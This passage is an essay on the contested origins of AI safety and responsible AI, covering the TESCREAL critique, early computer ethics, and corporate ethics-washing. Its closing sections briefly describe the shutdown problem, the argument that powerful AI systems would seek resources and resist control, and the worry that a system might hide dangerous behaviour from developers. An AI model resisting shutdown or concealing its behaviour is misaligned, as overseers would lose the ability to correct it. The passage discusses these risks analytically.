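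The link to eugenics depends mostly on transhumanism. Eugenicists and transhumanists both want to improve human beings, so they must decide which traits count as improvements. This shared aim isn't enough to establish the link, because a person who takes a drug to improve her own memory isn't controlling who has children. Establishing the link also requires evidence that transhumanists kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking some groups of people above others. Even with that evidence, the link would be weaker for anyone who didn't come to AI through transhumanism. Brennan points out that effective altruists often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, and complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all.

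Globaia, a website that restates Gebru and Torres's paper for a general audience, answers part of the charge of guilt by association. It notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies shares all the views, that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to AGI. On this reading, Gebru and Torres aren't accusing individual researchers of anything.

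The narrower claim is easier to defend but shows less about AI safety. It cannot show what motivates particular researchers, such as the professors who treated FTX money as just another grant. The early Singularity Institute wanted both to build AGI and to prevent the harm it might do, but these are different aims. Timelines Wiki describes the years from 2013 as a separation from transhumanism, in which the institute became MIRI and sold the "Singularity" brand. The new name shows that the organisation wanted a different reputation, but its members' beliefs may have changed little.

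Torres also argues that the ideologies are "profoundly dangerous", because people who expect a future paradise could justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. Brennan replies that strange thought experiments about such sacrifices are normal in moral philosophy, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. Brennan concedes that effective altruists and rationalists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that the danger comes from this. But Brennan thinks the main disagreement is about facts, because someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within 30 years can worry about it without any theory about trillions of future people.

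### Computer ethics before AI ethics

Wiener was also a precursor of responsible AI. Tollon and Vallor begin their chronology with his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and his thoughts on how information technology might affect happiness, security, freedom and health. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, writes that Wiener began lecturing on the social and ethical challenges of computers soon after the Second World War. According to Tollon and Vallor, he never said he was founding a new branch of ethics. Others later described his work that way, much as they did for AI safety.

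In the 1960s the computer scientist Donn Parker complained that people "left their ethics at the door" when they entered a computer centre. He pushed the ACM to adopt professional guidelines, which it did in 1966. Ten years later Joseph Weizenbaum, alarmed by how people had reacted to his conversation program ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. He argued that a computer can decide, because it can calculate, but that choosing takes judgment and belongs to people. A hospital that adopted his view might let a model sort patients' records but not determine who gets treatment.

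Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that designers can build their values into objects. His example was the low bridges on Long Island that kept buses, and therefore many poor and Black New Yorkers, away from a beach. Winner thought Robert Moses, who was in charge of the design, had intended this. Other scholars have since disputed his account of Moses, but the idea became central to responsible AI. Researchers who study the hospital model similarly look for the assumptions behind its use of days in hospital.

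Walter Maner coined the term "computer ethics" in the late 1970s, and he and Deborah Johnson disagreed about what was new in it. Johnson, who published a textbook on the subject in 1985, thought computers gave old moral problems a new twist, while Maner thought they created problems that would not otherwise exist. Johnson might see the hospital's treatment of rural patients as an old injustice in a new form, while Maner might point to a ranking that nobody in the hospital could explain. James Moor argued that computers raise new problems because people can make them do almost anything that has inputs, outputs and logical steps in between, so they keep being used in situations for which nobody has made rules.

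By 1999 computer ethics had a name, a textbook, two conference series and its own journal. It was already a field by those measures, 15 years before fairness researchers met in Montreal in 2014. If responsible AI is simply a continuation of computer ethics, it began earlier than either 2014 or 2016.

But Tollon and Vallor's own account gives reasons to doubt such a simple continuation. They write that the forerunners of responsible AI in the 1990s were mostly philosophers and social scientists who had little to do with computing departments. Efforts to turn computer ethics into professional standards had limited impact, partly because software developers resisted them. AI ethics had not really emerged as a separate field by 2010. The Montreal organisers were replying to the White House, and they wanted, among other things, a formal definition of fairness. Later researchers may have taken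 their questions from computer ethics, but their methods came largely from machine learning. Still, the question now discussed at FAccT of whether to hand a decision to a computer at all is close to the one Weizenbaum asked in 1976.

Tollon and Vallor date the first conference on the ethics of AI to 2012. It covered the impact and risks of artificial general intelligence, including superintelligent beings and whether AI systems would remain predictable. Tollon and Vallor regret that it paid more attention to a speculative future than to bias or discrimination, but they include it because of the word "ethics". A historian of AI safety could also claim the conference, without regretting its focus. The people who discussed superintelligence there would fit more easily into Burden's history than into Tollon and Vallor's.

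### Did companies invent responsible AI?

A more suspicious account holds that technology companies promoted ethics and responsibility to look trustworthy and to persuade governments that regulation was unnecessary. Tollon and Vallor don't go that far, but they trace the label "responsible AI" to companies and write that responsible AI as a form of governance came from the companies' wish, and sometimes their need, to regulate themselves. They also warn of "ethics washing", in which a company uses talk of responsibility to cover unethical practices. For instance, it might define responsible AI so narrowly that its own experts appear to have solved the problem already.

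The companies' later actions give this history some support, because a company that gives up its principles when they become expensive probably held them at least partly for its image. Tollon and Vallor report that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter all disbanded responsible AI teams after the race to sell generative AI began. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons.

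Competition explains the timing of the closures better than a desire to avoid regulation does. Meta and Microsoft disbanded teams in 2023, when the European Union was about a year from passing its AI Act and Britain and the United States were setting up safety institutes. If the teams had existed mainly to keep regulators away, that would have been a strange time to close them. Still, companies may have several motives at once, and the people who set up a team need not be the people who close it.

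The main objection to a history that starts with the companies is that the research came first, both at the Montreal workshop and in computer ethics. Johnson published her textbook more than 30 years before Google published its principles. Such a history would also make it hard to explain why fairness researchers have criticised the companies so often, and why the research continued after several of the teams had gone.

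The companies may still have changed the field's size and direction. Tollon and Vallor cite a count of articles with both AI and ethics in the title, which rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020. The companies published most of their principles during those years, but so did the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Journalists were also reporting on biased systems in courts and recruitment. The count doesn't show which of these developments drew researchers to the subject. Companies can also take over a field that other people started, which is closer to what critics of FAccT's sponsors feared.

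### Credit and trust

Histories often credit one founder because it makes a simpler story. Burden writes that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, but Timelines Wiki also lists Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as founders. Where a history starts also affects how respectable a field looks. When Dafoe and Russell answered Etzioni in 2016, they wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that nobody had solved it yet. This was true, and it let them defend the concern by citing an eminent mathematician instead of an online forum. A critic who starts the same history with transhumanism can make the same concern look disreputable. Both choices can be boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, whether or not the history is accurate.

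None of this determines whether the concern is justified. Burden describes a difficulty that Soares and others found in the shutdown problem from MIRI's agenda. Even if designers make a system value being shut down exactly as much as carrying on, it has a reason to take large risks and then force a shutdown unless things go extremely well. Readers can check this reasoning without knowing who paid for it, just as they can check Chouldechova's formula about error rates without knowing that she has worked for Microsoft.

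Some of the sharpest critics of the founders' ideas take the dangers seriously. One argument for existential risk is that most possible goals would lead a powerful system to seek resources and resist control. Ben Garfinkel objected that what is true of most possible designs may not be true of the designs people choose. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include an open window, but passengers don't find windows open in flight, because engineers have good reason to close them. Developers might likewise notice dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and design it out. Burden finds the evidence on this unclear, partly because a system might learn to hide such behaviour before anyone noticed it.

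A field's origins matter more where outsiders have to rely on somebody's judgment. Burden cites a detailed evaluation that put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 per cent. No calculation can confirm such a figure, so it is reasonable to ask whether the people who make these estimates share friends, funders and assumptions. When auditors declare a hiring test fair, it is equally reasonable to ask who paid for the audit, because the auditors had to decide what to measure. Origins also matter for the topics researchers avoid, such as direct criticism of technology companies, which Benthall found to be rare at FAT\* 2018. Checking the mathematics in the papers that did appear would not have revealed this gap.
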